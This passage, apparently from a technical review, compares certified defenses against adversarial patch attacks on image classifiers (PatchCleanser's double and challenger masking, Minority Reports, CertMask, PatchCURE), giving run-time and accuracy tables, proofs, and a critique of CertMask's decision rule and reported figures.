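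The published code doesn't stop early. It takes 16 images at a time, classifies them under each of the 666 mask pairs and saves the labels. It then uses these labels to work out which images get a certificate and what double masking would return on each clean image. Saxena and colleagues reuse their predictions in the same way. Saving the predictions lets the defender try a different decision rule on the clean test images without running the network again.

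According to the instructions that come with the code, the run on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 38–40 hours on one GPU with the ViT, and 16–17 hours with the ResNet or the ResMLP. These estimates are rough, because the same instructions give half an hour for 5,000 images with the ViT, which would take about four hours at the speed of the full run. In a separate guide to reproducing the experiments, Xiang and colleagues estimate three hours to two days per experiment.

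### Accuracy against run time

The defender can reduce the computation needed for both inference and certification by using fewer masks, but the masks must then be larger. Jacob and colleagues therefore treat the number of masks as a computational budget.

Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 random ImageNet images, using a ViT and masks for a 2% patch. They processed one image at a time on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018.

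| Classifier | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, undefended | 16.7 ms | 84.8% | – |
| ViT with 4 masks | 78.8 ms | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| ViT with 36 masks | 672.4 ms | 83.8% | 62.2% |

The undefended accuracy is for the full validation set. Going from 4 to 36 masks made the defense 8.5 times slower. It raised certified robust accuracy by 17.9 points but clean accuracy by only 1.1 points.

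With 36 masks, the defense takes about as long as 40 undefended passes. The first round accounts for 36 of these, so the second round and all other work add only about four passes per image on average. Clean images with a certificate never reach the second round, so the extra time comes from the other 38%, at about 11 passes each. A faster second round can therefore reduce the average time for clean images by only about a tenth, but it helps much more when an attacker creates many disagreers.

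Some earlier defenses were much faster because they run the network only once. BagCert took about 14 ms per image and the best PatchGuard variant took 44.2 ms. But double masking with only four masks certified far more images than either. Band voting, which classifies every band of the image separately, took 4.7 seconds.

With 36 masks, the defense takes 672 ms per image, or about 1.5 images per second. For video, Xiang and colleagues suggest applying it to a subset of the frames. At 30 frames per second, one GPU could process every 21st frame with 36 masks, or every third frame with four. For the frames in between, the system would have to reuse the last defended label or use the undefended classifier's prediction.

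These figures are hard to update because Lyu and colleagues, who used the same three backbones in *CertMask*, don't report how long their defense takes per image, and neither do Saxena and colleagues. Newer hardware would shorten all the times in the table, but 36 masks will still take at least 36 times as long as no defense if the program runs the passes one after another.

### Challenger masking

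Xiang and colleagues also propose a second round in which the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of masks. They call it challenger masking. Instead of testing each disagreer against every second mask, it compares two masks at a time:

1. Classify the image under each mask on its own, as in double masking.
2. Pick one mask at random as the candidate.
3. If all the remaining masks have the same label, return that label.
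4. Otherwise, pick a random remaining mask whose label differs from the candidate's. This is the challenger. Apply both masks to the image together and classify the result.
5. If the result is the challenger's label, discard the candidate and make the challenger the new candidate. If it is any other label, discard the challenger. Go back to step 3.

The guarantee has the same condition as double masking, two-mask correctness on the clean image. Let c be a mask that hides the patch and let y be the true label. The proof for double masking showed that the classifier returns y under c alone and under c together with any other mask. The algorithm only ever compares c with a mask that has a label other than y, and there are two possibilities:

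- If c is the candidate, the result is y, which is not the challenger's label, so the algorithm discards the challenger.
- If c is the challenger, the result is y, which is its own label, so the algorithm discards the candidate.

The algorithm therefore never discards c. When only one label is left, c is still among the remaining masks, so that label is y.

Each comparison takes one forward pass and removes one mask. At least one of the 36 masks always remains, so there are at most 35 comparisons. With the 36 passes of the first round, the total is at most 71, or 2N − 1 for N masks.

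Challenger masking can reach this limit. If a patch produces "cat" under 35 masks and only the last mask gives "dog", the algorithm has to discard all 35 before it can return "dog". Double masking also takes at most 71 passes here, because there is only one disagreer to test. Challenger masking uses fewer passes when there are many disagreers, since double masking may then need hundreds.

### Why challenger masking makes more mistakes on clean images

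Challenger masking accepts a disagreer under a weaker condition than double masking does, so its clean accuracy is lower. Xiang and colleagues call the loss on ImageNet slight and plot it without giving a number.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a clean photograph of a dog gets the label "dog" under masks A, B and C and "cat" under masks D and E. The algorithm starts with A as the candidate and makes these comparisons:

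| Candidate | Challenger | Label under both masks | Discarded mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | cat | A |
| D | B | dog | D |
| B | E | cat | B |
| E | C | cat | C |

Only E is left, so challenger masking returns "cat". Suppose A and E together would have given "dog". Challenger masking never tries this pair, because it has already discarded A. Double masking rejects D because of B and E because of A, then returns the majority label, "dog".

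A label that matches neither mask's label can also cause mistakes. Xiang and colleagues write that a mask wins if the result with both masks agrees with its own label, but in their pseudocode the candidate also survives if the result is a third label. For example, a candidate labelled "cat" survives if adding a mask labelled "dog" gives "fox", although this result would be enough to reject it in double masking.

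The guarantee holds whatever order the masks are picked in. The pseudocode picks them at random, so it can return different labels for the same uncertified image on different runs. The published code avoids this by starting with the first mask and always taking the first eligible challenger.

A defender can also use these comparisons to speed up double masking without changing its answers. This combination does not come from the published papers. Double masking returns the label of a stable mask (one whose label no second mask changes) if there is one, and the majority label otherwise. The comparisons never discard a stable mask, for the same reason that they never discard c. The defender can therefore make the comparisons first and look at the one remaining label:

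- If it is the majority label, double masking would return it too, so the defense can stop after at most 71 passes.
- If it is a different label, the defense runs the usual second-round test on the remaining masks only. It returns their label if one of them passes and the majority label if none does.

The worst-case number of passes still grows with the square of the number of masks, because many masks with the same label may remain. But when only one mask remains, the whole procedure takes at most 106 passes.

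### Running the masked copies together

The 36 first-round predictions don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process the masked copies as one batch. The times above don't include this speedup. The published code sends the masked copies of a single image through the network one at a time.

Batching could cut the first round from 600 ms to about 150 ms, judging by the certification run. That run makes 33.3 million passes in about 39 hours with the ViT, or 4.2 ms per pass, compared with 16.7 ms for one image at a time. The estimate is rough because it relies on the approximate run times in the instructions, and the hardware may have been different.

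Xiang and colleagues suggest spreading the copies over several GPUs. If each of the eight GPUs in their workstation processed one copy at a time, the first round would take five steps, or about 84 ms plus the time to move data.

Batching makes better use of the hardware but doesn't reduce the number of passes. It saves little time on a GPU that is already busy with other images. In the second round, it also conflicts with stopping early, because the classifier labels all 35 copies in a batch even if the first label would have been enough to reject the disagreer.

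The proof still holds with batching as long as the same masked image always gets the same label. Computers can round intermediate results differently depending on the hardware and how the program groups the images. Xiang and colleagues expect this to change their accuracy figures by less than 0.1 points between GPUs. But an image could in principle pass certification by a tiny margin on one machine and get a different label on another. The defender can avoid this by certifying only images on which the true label leads by more than the rounding error.

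### Using a lighter backbone

The defender can also speed up each pass by switching to a smaller or faster network and certifying again. The next table compares the three PatchCleanser backbones on ImageNet. The per-image times are for images processed one at a time, and the last column gives the estimated time to certify the whole validation set in batches.

| Backbone | Undefended | 4 masks | 36 masks | Certification run |
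|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 12.9 ms | 60.2 ms | 569.5 ms | 16–17 hours |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.7 ms | 78.8 ms | 672.4 ms | 38–40 hours |
| ResMLP-S24 | 21.7 ms | 91.8 ms | 834.8 ms | 16–17 hours |

The ResMLP was the slowest network on single images but took less than half as long as the ViT in the certification run. When a GPU processes one image at a time, fixed overhead for each layer takes up much of the runtime, but in a large batch the amount of arithmetic matters more. Defenders should therefore compare backbones at the batch size they plan to use.

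Replacing the ViT with the ResNet shortens the time for 36 masks by 15% but lowers certified robust accuracy by about nine points. Using fewer masks with the ViT is probably better. If the time is proportional to the number of masks, the ViT would take about 470 ms with 25 masks, less than the ResNet takes with 36. The masks would be only slightly wider (70 pixels instead of 64), and certified robust accuracy changes slowly at this end of the range.

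Training with Greedy Cutout can save even more passes. It did almost as well with nine masks as random Cutout did with 36, so a defender willing to spend more compute on training could cut the first round to a quarter of the passes.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks designed to need little computation. They did not test it with double masking.

### Skipping hidden blocks in a Vision Transformer

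A Vision Transformer does as much computation on a blank image block as on any other. Since a ViT can process a varying number of blocks, the program could leave out those that a mask hides completely. This would reduce the computation in each pass but not the number of passes.

With the default masks, the saving is small. A 64 × 64 mask aligned with the block edges would completely hide 16 of the 196 blocks in ViT-B/16, but most masks in the 6 × 6 grid are not aligned. On average, each of the 36 masks completely hides about 11 blocks, or 6% of the image. For a 112 × 112 patch, the masks are 130 pixels wide and completely hide about 54 blocks on average, or 27%.

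Removing a block may produce different labels than blanking it, so the defender has to certify the modified network. Weights from masked autoencoding may suit this method because that pretraining also gives the network only the visible blocks.

The proof still holds if the program chooses which blocks to skip based on the mask positions or the masked image, because both are the same for the clean and the attacked image once a mask hides the patch. Choosing the blocks based on the unmasked image, or reusing features the network computed from it, would break the proof, because the patch could then influence the prediction even under a mask that hides it.

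This rules out the most obvious way to share work between masks in an ordinary ViT. After the first attention layer, each block's features can depend on every visible block, including those inside the patch. Xiang and colleagues avoid the problem in *PATCHCURE* by limiting how far the patch's influence can spread in the early layers. Those layers run only once, and double masking then covers parts of the resulting feature map. According to its *Artifact Appendix* (2024), the fastest versions are about as efficient as undefended networks.

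## Can one round of masks replace two?

Dropping the second round would cut certification from 666 masked copies per image to 36, and an attacker could no longer slow the defense down by creating disagreers. One round can still guarantee that no patch causes a wrong answer without an alert, provided the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask of a covering set. The defender returns a label if all the one-mask predictions agree, and raises an alert otherwise. On any attacked version of the image, the classifier still predicts the true label under the mask that hides the patch. If the other predictions match it, the defender returns the true label, and if any of them differs, the defender raises an alert. After an alert, the defender still doesn't know the label.

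### Minority Reports

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd and colleagues built a more tolerant version of this detector for small images. Against a 5 × 5 patch, they slide a 7 × 7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time. Wherever the patch is, a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring mask positions hides it completely, so the attacker can't influence those nine predictions. On a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, the simplest version works as follows:

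1. Classify the image under each of the 22 × 22 = 484 mask positions.
2. Look at every 3 × 3 block of neighbouring predictions. If all nine labels agree, the block votes for that label; otherwise it abstains. There are 20 × 20 = 400 blocks.
3. If only one label has votes, return it. If two or more labels have votes, raise an alarm.

A few scattered mistakes on a clean image cause abstentions instead of a false alarm, because a wrong label needs nine neighbouring predictions to get a vote. The certificate is stricter and requires all 400 blocks to vote for the true label on the clean image. For any attacked version, at least one block then keeps that vote, so the defense either returns the true label or raises an alarm. If one block abstains on the clean image, the attacker might put the patch where that block hides it and change all the other votes without raising an alarm.

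The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold. It drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores for a label, averages the rest, and records a vote if the average is high enough. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more abstentions, so clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. McCoyd and colleagues report three settings for each dataset, averaged over four training runs:

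| Dataset | Low threshold, clean / certified | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% / 77.6% | 90.6% / 62.1% | 92.4% / 43.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85.4% / 84.3% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 93.9% / 42.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 95.1% / 94.9% | 99.0% / 75.8% | 99.4% / 64.2% |

They compare these figures with Chiang and colleagues' 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The clean figures can be compared directly because a false alarm counts as an error, but the certified figures can't. Chiang and colleagues' certificate guarantees the correct label, while this one guarantees either the correct label or an alarm.

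McCoyd and colleagues also had to train on masked images, and found the defense "extremely ineffective" without this training. They gave the network a second input that marks the hidden pixels and changed its convolutions to handle them, so their own experiments did not use off-the-shelf classifiers.

One example in the paper shows why an alarm can't simply be turned into a label. Most of the predictions for a handwritten digit are "3", but a cluster of neighbouring masks gives "5". The image was clean, and the classifier got it wrong when those masks hid a particular stroke, but a 5 with a patch that only those masks hide could have produced the same predictions.

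### How much does recovery cost?

Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and double masking with the same type of Vision Transformer and the same mask set, on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of the images, compared with 62.1% for double masking. With the threshold set for a clean accuracy of about 84%, however, both defenses certified about 60%, so double masking always returned a label with almost no loss in certified accuracy.

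The 12-point difference is roughly what one would expect from the certificates. The simple detector certifies an image if the classifier is right under each mask alone. Double masking also requires it to be right under every pair of masks, so it certifies only images that the detector also certifies.

Detection may still be the better choice when the patch is large or the object is small, since a patch that covers the whole object can leave nothing from which to recover the label. *PatchCensor* (2021) argues for detection in these cases and applies it to patches of up to 25% of the image. Most published masking defenses aim for detection rather than recovery. *CrossCert*'s 2024 review of the field cited five works on masking for detection and one for recovery.

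### Why a majority vote needs huge masks

The obvious way to get a label from one round of masks is to return the label predicted most often. An attacker can make the classifier predict the same wrong label for every masked copy in which the patch is visible, so this method is safe only if more than half of the masks hide the patch, wherever it is.

How large would the masks have to be? The following calculation does not come from the published papers. Take square masks with a side of m pixels, a 224 × 224 image and a 32 × 32 patch. The patch has 193² possible locations, and one mask hides it at (m − 31)² of them. If more than half of the masks hide the patch at every location, then the average mask hides it at more than half of the locations. This gives

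(m − 31)² > 193² / 2,

so m − 31 must be at least 137 and m at least 168. Each mask would cover 56% of the image, compared with 8% for the default masks in double masking.

Even 168 pixels is not enough for ordinary masks. More than half of them would have to hide a patch in the top left corner, and more than half a patch in the bottom right corner, so at least one mask would have to hide both. A square that contains opposite corners of the image covers all of it.

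Masks that wrap around from one edge of the image to the opposite edge avoid this problem. If the defender uses every possible position of such a mask, the share of masks that hide any given patch is ((m − 31)/224)². This share first exceeds one half at m = 190, where each mask covers 72% of the image.

Voting defenses therefore show the classifier only a small part of the image each time. A 19-pixel band, for example, leaves 8% of a 224-pixel-wide image visible. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), which deals with classifiers that label every pixel, scatters the visible part over the image in small blocks. In one of its layouts, each of K masked copies shows about 1/K of the pixels, and a patch can touch at most three copies. For the untouched copies to form a strict majority, there must be at least seven copies, each with about 14% of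 the image visible. Scattered blocks probably give a classifier more information about the scene than a narrow band does, but most of the image is still hidden.

### CertMask's rule

*CertMask*, which Lyu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tries to recover the label with one round of small masks. At least k masks hide the patch at every location, either because the same grid is repeated k times (Replicated Tiling) or because shifted grids overlap (Offset Tiling). The defense classifies the image once under each mask and chooses a label as follows:

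1. If all the predictions agree, return their label.
2. Otherwise, if one label has exactly k votes, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most frequent label.

The second step is new. Suppose a patch makes the classifier output "cat" for every copy where any of the patch is visible. The k copies whose masks hide it completely still get the true label, "dog". "Dog" then has exactly k votes, and the defense returns it even if hundreds of copies are labeled "cat".

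According to the abstract, the paper proves that the coverage condition is sufficient for certification. But its four theorems are about how many masks are needed to cover the patch, and none involves the classifier's labels or the decision rule. Coverage guarantees that the true label has at least k votes if the classifier is right under the masks that cover the patch, whereas the rule is to look for a label with exactly k votes.

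An example with ten masks shows why this matters. Let k = 2, so two masks hide the patch, and suppose that the classifier labels the clean photograph "dog" under all ten masks. The attacker can influence the other eight predictions. The table shows what can happen:

| Votes for "dog" | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "fox" | What the rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | "dog", with exactly two votes |
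| 3 | 7 | 0 | "cat", the most frequent label |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | "cat", with exactly two votes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | unclear, since two labels have exactly two votes |

In the second row, one more mask gives the true label even though part of the patch is visible. With this extra vote, the rule no longer chooses the true label. The attacker therefore does better with a patch that fools seven copies than with one that fools eight. The attacker can look for such a patch because the threat model allows them to know the rule. In the third row, the attacker gives "cat" exactly the number of votes a label needs for the rule to choose it.

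The rule can fail even if the patch fools every copy in which it is visible, because more than k masks hide some locations. In the main ImageNet experiment, k = 6 comes from threefold coverage along one axis and twofold coverage along the other. On the second axis, the 48-pixel masks start 8 pixels apart, and each hides a 32-pixel patch that starts 0 to 16 pixels after the mask does. A patch that starts level with one mask therefore also lies inside the two before it. That makes three masks along this axis and at least nine altogether.

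This happens at about one location in eight. If the attacker puts the patch there and gets "cat" from all the other copies, the true label has at least nine votes. No label has exactly six votes, so the defense returns "cat". The published rule can give the wrong answer even when every prediction on the clean image is right.

### Could a different rule work?

No repair to the rule can provide a guarantee with small masks. This includes trusting a label with at least k votes, or using the positions of the masks as well as the number of votes. The argument for this is again not from the published papers.

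Suppose there are two patch locations, P and Q, that no single mask hides at the same time. Now suppose the defender gets "dog" under every mask that hides P, and "cat" under all the others. This list of labels has two possible explanations:

- The image is a photograph of a dog with a patch at P. The masks that hide the patch correctly give "dog", and the attacker has produced "cat" everywhere else.
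- The image is a photograph of a cat with a patch at Q. The masks that hide the patch correctly give "cat". The attacker has produced "dog" under the masks that hide P, which is possible because none of them hides Q, and has left the remaining labels alone.

The classifier may be right about both clean photographs under every mask. The defender still gets the same list of labels in both cases, so a rule based on that list returns the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of the images, even if the defender knows the position of every mask.

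CertMask's 48-pixel masks leave some pairs of patch locations that no single mask can hide. If one 32-pixel patch starts at column 0 and another at column 96, a mask would have to be at least 128 pixels wide to hide both, even if it could wrap around the image edge. Increasing k adds more small masks, but none that hides both locations.

The argument assumes an arbitrary classifier. A particular network may never behave this way, but to prove that, the defender would need information about its predictions on patched images. The defender can't get that information from correct predictions under single masks on the clean image.

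Conversely, if every two patch locations have a mask that hides both, a single round can recover the label. The defender looks for a location where all the masks that hide it give the same label, and returns that label. The patch's actual location passes this test with the true label. Any other location that passes shares a mask with the actual location, so its label must be the same.

An easy way to build such a set is to combine the masks of an ordinary covering set in pairs. For the 6 × 6 grid, the 630 pairs of different masks are enough. One round can therefore replace two if it includes every two-mask copy of the image, but the defender must classify all 630 copies for each image, whereas double masking usually stops after 36 on a clean image.

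In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues describe the same pattern in existing defenses. Detection needs only one mask at a time to raise a warning, while recovery tests the suspicious copies with a second mask. Against two patches, by their count, detection takes two masks and recovery takes four.

### What do the reported percentages measure?

Lyu and colleagues report much higher certified robust accuracy than PatchCleanser with the same three backbones. These are their ImageNet results for a 2% patch:

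| Backbone | Clean, CertMask | Certified, CertMask | Certified, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 81.7% | 69.8% | 53.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.0% | 69.8% | 53.8% |

The ViT's clean accuracy is 0.3 points below the undefended network's. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, the same type of network certified 96.4% of images, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

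The paper defines certified robust accuracy as the share of images for which its certification procedure verifies that no allowed patch changes the prediction, but it does not give the procedure's steps. The results suggest that the procedure checks whether the classifier is right under each mask on its own, which is the condition for detection.

One clue is how slowly certified accuracy falls as the masks grow. The ViT's drops from about 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks. In PatchCleanser's experiments, where the classifier has to be right under every pair of masks, the same type of network certified 46.1% with 90-pixel masks and 20.5% with 130-pixel masks. If the ViT had to be right under pairs of 120-pixel masks, its certified accuracy would almost certainly be far below 62%.

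If this reading is correct, the 75.5% is a detection figure. The fair comparison would be with the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached on PatchCleanser's mask set, and the gain would shrink from 13.4 points to 1.2. CertMask's masks are also smaller, at 48 pixels instead of 64, which should make each copy easier to classify.

The experiments on k support the same conclusion. With a 3% patch, 56-pixel masks and a ViT, certified accuracy is 78.6% and clean accuracy is 82.0%, whether the defender uses one layer of masks or six identical layers. This is expected, because the classifier always returns the same label for the same masked image. Six copies of each mask multiply every vote count by six, and the rule's threshold also rises from one vote to six. Replicated Tiling therefore satisfies the definition of sixfold coverage but gives the defender no new information.

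Shifting the six layers provides new masked images, lowers certified accuracy to 74.0%, and raises clean accuracy to 84.5%. The drop in certified accuracy makes sense if an image has to be classified correctly under every mask, since more masks can now cause an error. Clean accuracy probably rises because of the decision rule. With one layer, a single misclassified copy can override all the others because its label has exactly one vote, whereas with six shifted layers a wrong label needs exactly six votes.

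Lyu and colleagues explain the improvement differently, saying that a larger k reduces the number of masks. But by their own formula, the number in this experiment rises from 196 with k = 1 to 1,080 with k = 6. They also credit some of the improvement to using fixed masks, where they say PatchCleanser uses randomised ones, but PatchCleanser's masks are on a fixed grid too.

The results for very large patches are harder to explain. The paper reports a certified accuracy of around 66.8% against a patch 130 pixels wide, which covers a third of the image. A mask must be wider than the patch to hide it, yet in the experiment on mask size, certified accuracy had already fallen to 62% with masks 120 pixels wide. Any recovery defense also needs images that stay recognisable with two patch-sized regions hidden, and two regions of this size can hide 65% of the image.

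### More passes, not fewer

Lyu and colleagues present CertMask as the cheaper defense because its forward passes grow only in proportion to the number of masks. But it needs far more masks than PatchCleanser. For the mask sizes in the paper's ImageNet experiments, the formula for Offset Tiling gives the following counts:

| Patch | Patch width | Mask width | Masks for k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 32 | 3,060 |
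| 2% | 32 | 48 | 1,176 |
| 3% | 39 | 56 | 1,080 |

Against a 2% patch, CertMask needs 1,176 passes for every image, about 33 times the 36 passes that PatchCleanser needs for a certified clean image and 1.8 times PatchCleanser's worst case of 666 passes with stored predictions. At 16.7 milliseconds per pass, the speed of PatchCleanser's ViT on one image at a time, CertMask would take about 20 seconds per image. Batching would reduce the time for both defenses.

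The number of passes is high because each mask is only 16 pixels wider than the patch. Larger masks would reduce it quickly but also lower certified accuracy. A single layer of masks needs far fewer passes, 196 by the paper's formula, but this is still more than five times as many as PatchCleanser's first round.

Challenger masking already keeps the number of passes proportional to the number of masks (at most 71 passes for 36 masks), and it has a proof of recovery.

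### The case for CertMask

A one-round defense that worked would have three advantages. Every image would take the same number of passes, so a patch could not cause delays. All the masked copies could go through the network in one batch, without waiting for the first round's labels. Certification would need one pass per mask instead of one per pair of masks.

CertMask's rule may also do well against many actual attacks. A patch usually produces the same wrong label in every copy where enough of it is visible. If every partly hidden patch still works, the true label will then get exactly k votes for most patch locations. Lyu and colleagues included the final majority vote to allow for ordinary mistakes on clean images, and the high clean accuracy suggests that it does. But this isn't a certificate, which has to cover the patches that an attacker designs against the rule.

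The masks could be used for certified detection if the defender returned a label only when all the masked copies agree and raised an alert otherwise. If the reported 75.5% is the share of images that the ViT labels correctly under every mask, it would be a valid certified figure for this detector. However, the detector's clean accuracy would also be 75.5%, not 84.5%, because it would raise a false alarm or return a wrong label on every other clean image.

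Lyu and colleagues published the paper on 14 March 2026, and AAAI's record lists no correction. The paper links to an extended version but not to code, and gives no run times. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently reproduced the results or published a critique of the paper or an attack on its decision rule. PatchCleanser has had more outside scrutiny. Xiang and colleagues released their code, and evaluators at the USENIX Security conference awarded it their badge for reproduced results.

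Releasing CertMask's certification code would show which condition the 75.5% measures. Researchers could also test the rule directly with fairly little compute by taking images that the procedure certifies, placing patches where nine masks hide them, and optimising the patch pixels to produce one wrong label under all the other masks.

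## What is gained by masking features inside the network instead of pixels?

PatchCURE, which Xiang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2024, applies double masking partway through the network, so only the layers after that point have to run again for each mask. Its fastest version classifies 189.9 images per second, compared with 191.7 for an undefended Vision Transformer on the same GPU and 2.1 for PatchCleanser. It certifies 44.2% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, 17 percentage points fewer than PatchCleanser.

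### Why masking the features of an ordinary network fails

A mask inside a network protects the prediction only if it hides every feature whose receptive field touches the patch. In an ordinary ViT, every feature's receptive field does so after a single attention layer, as Xiang and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides, so the mask would have to cover the whole feature map.

PatchCURE's ViT version divides the image blocks into fixed groups and, before masking, allows attention only within each group. With nine blocks, ordinary attention connects 36 pairs, while attention within three groups of three connects only nine. A patch inside one group can't affect the other two, no matter how many of these restricted layers the network has. After masking, the network uses ordinary attention and can combine evidence from the whole image. The convolutional version uses BagNet for the layers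 before masking.

### How many features can a patch corrupt?

Consider one axis of the image. Let neighbouring features be d pixels apart, and let each depend on v consecutive pixels, so feature number t depends on pixels td to td + v − 1. A patch of width p that starts at pixel j overlaps this range if

j − v + 1 ≤ td ≤ j + p − 1.

There are p + v − 1 whole numbers between these limits, and only every d-th one is a multiple of d. The patch can therefore corrupt at most

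q = ⌈(p + v − 1)/d⌉

neighbouring features. If v = 17 and d = 8, for example, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt 48/8 = 6 features along each axis, or a 6 × 6 block. If v and d are both 1, the features are just pixels and q equals p.

The mask size follows the same rule, with q in place of the patch width, so each mask is q features wide at PatchCURE's default stride of 1.

In the ViT version the groups don't overlap, and a patch that touches a group can corrupt all of it. We can therefore treat each group as a single feature, with v and d both equal to the group's width in pixels. ViT-B/16 has 14 × 14 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, and PatchCURE groups them in three ways. For a 32 × 32 patch, the formula gives:

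| Blocks per group | Pixels per group | Groups a patch can reach | Masks | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 2 × 2 of 7 × 7 | 36 | 8% | 16% |
| 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 3 of 14 | 12 | 21% | 43% |
| 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 29% | 57% |

The 2 × 2 groups produce almost the same masks as PatchCleanser's default grid. The strips need far fewer masks, but each mask is larger because a small patch can corrupt a strip along its whole length.

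### The proof with features in place of pixels

Let G be the part of the network before the masks and H the part after them, so the undefended classifier computes H(G(x)). For an attacked version z of a clean image x, the feature maps G(z) and G(x) can differ only in the block that the patch can reach. If ρ is a grid with 0 in this block and 1 everywhere else, then

G(z) = ρ ⊙ G(x) + (1 − ρ) ⊙ u

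for some array u. This is the formula for a patch attack, with the feature map as the image. A mask c that hides the block gives G(z) ⊙ c = G(x) ⊙ c, which is the equation that the original proof rests on. Nothing in that proof requires the array to be a picture. The defense therefore returns the true label y under every allowed patch if the masks cover every possible block and

H(G(x) ⊙ b₀ ⊙ b₁) = y for every pair of masks b₀ and b₁.

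The defender checks this condition by running G once on the clean image and H once for each distinct pair of masks, which is 21 pairs for six masks and 78 for twelve.

The certificate allows the features u to take any value, but a real attacker can only produce features that some choice of pixels would give. The certificate can therefore reject images whose classification no real patch could change.

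The proof also requires that none of the patch's influence bypasses the mask. A ViT normally has an extra token that gathers information from all the blocks for the final classification. If the groups shared this token before masking, it could spread the patch's influence from one group to the others. PatchCURE's local attention adds and removes these tokens as it rearranges the blocks into groups, which takes a little time.

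### What a pass costs after the split

Let f be the share of the network's computation that comes before the masks. With N masks, the first round costs

f + N(1 − f)

forward passes, and each extra prediction in the second round costs 1 − f. ViT-B has 12 attention layers of about equal cost, so a split after k layers gives f = k/12. The next table shows what happened when Xiang and colleagues moved the split with 14 × 2 groups, against a 2% patch on ImageNet. They measured speed on an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, with clean images in batches of four. The passes come from the formula.

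| Layers before the masks | Passes in first round | Images per second | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 19.7 | 82.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 4.75 | 23.9 | 82.1% | 47.8% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 34.4 | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| 9 | 2.25 | 58.4 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 77.2 | 79.8% | 46.2% |
| 11 | 1.42 | 109.0 | 79.1% | 45.9% |
| 12 | about 1 | 189.9 | 78.3% | 44.2% |

In the last row, only an average over the features and a linear classifier remain after the masks, so repeating them costs almost nothing.

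With six layers before the masks, the defense is measured to be 5.6 times slower than the undefended ViT, while the formula predicts 3.5 times. Second rounds explain part of the gap, since the defense needs an estimated 4.3 times as many arithmetic operations as the undefended network. The rest is probably overhead from handling the masked copies.

Masking features early in the network saves little computation, because the saving is proportional to f, the share of the network's computation that comes before the masks. With 36 masks, f would have to be 93% to cut the first round to a tenth of its original computation.

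A late split also limits how much an attacker can slow the defense down. With six masks applied after six layers, and with predictions stored, the worst case takes 0.5 + 21 × 0.5 = 11 passes, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser.

For a single image, the undefended ViT took 7.5 ms, the fastest 14 × 2 version 10.3 ms and PatchCleanser 460.6 ms. The fastest version therefore adds 2.8 ms when images arrive one at a time, even though it processes almost as many images per second as the undefended ViT.

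### Where the accuracy goes

PatchCURE loses accuracy because its masks may hide more of the image than PatchCleanser's and because its early layers have less context. We can separate these effects by comparing masks placed before the first attention layer with masks placed after the last one.

| Blocks per group | Before the first layer: clean / certified | Images per second | After the last layer: clean / certified | Images per second |
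|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 82.5% / 61.6% | 2.0 | 71.3% / 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 14 × 1 | 82.5% / 53.8% | 8.3 | 76.3% / 47.1% | 182.0 |
| 14 × 2 | 82.2% / 47.8% | 19.7 | 78.3% / 44.2% | 189.9 |

When the masks come before the first layer, all three networks have unrestricted attention and differ mainly in their masks. Replacing small squares with wide strips lowers certified robust accuracy by almost 14 points but hardly lowers clean accuracy. The 2 × 2 version in the first row is nearly the same defense as PatchCleanser, the case where no layers come before the masks.

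When the masks come after the last layer, the small masks of the 2 × 2 groups no longer help much. The network with these groups never relates one 32 × 32 square to another before the final average, and its clean accuracy drops by 11 points. Strips provide more context, so their clean accuracy drops less. The three versions are within three points of one another in certified robust accuracy.

Masking halfway through the network can keep most of the accuracy. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues trained the 14 × 1 version with six layers before the masks and got 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified robust accuracy. The latter is 0.4 points below the version with no layers before the masks, even though the first round takes 6.5 passes instead of 12 by the formula. For these strips, nearly all the loss in certified accuracy comes from restricting the second half of the network.

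Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32 × 32 patches. The attack had full access to the network but ignored the masks. Accuracy fell to zero without a defence, while PatchCURE labelled 62.2% of the patched images correctly.

Wide strips become a bigger problem as the patch grows. A 64-pixel patch can reach three of the seven 14 × 2 strips, so two masks can hide 86% of the feature map. With 2 × 2 groups, two masks hide at most 37%. When Xiang and colleagues tested larger patches, the fastest 14 × 2 version lost certified accuracy most quickly, and PatchCleanser lost it most slowly.

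Changing how many layers come before the masks can also substitute for changing the size of the network. ViT-Large with all 24 attention layers before the masks processed 58.0 images per second. ViT-Base with nine of its 12 layers before the masks ran at the same speed, came close to ViT-Large's accuracy, and used less than half the memory.

### How much of the 18-point gain comes from double masking?

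Xiang and colleagues report a gain of about 18 points in certified robust accuracy over earlier defenses that run about as fast as an undefended network. The best of those was PatchGuard. These are the ImageNet results against a 2% patch, including Vision Transformer defenses that vote over image bands:

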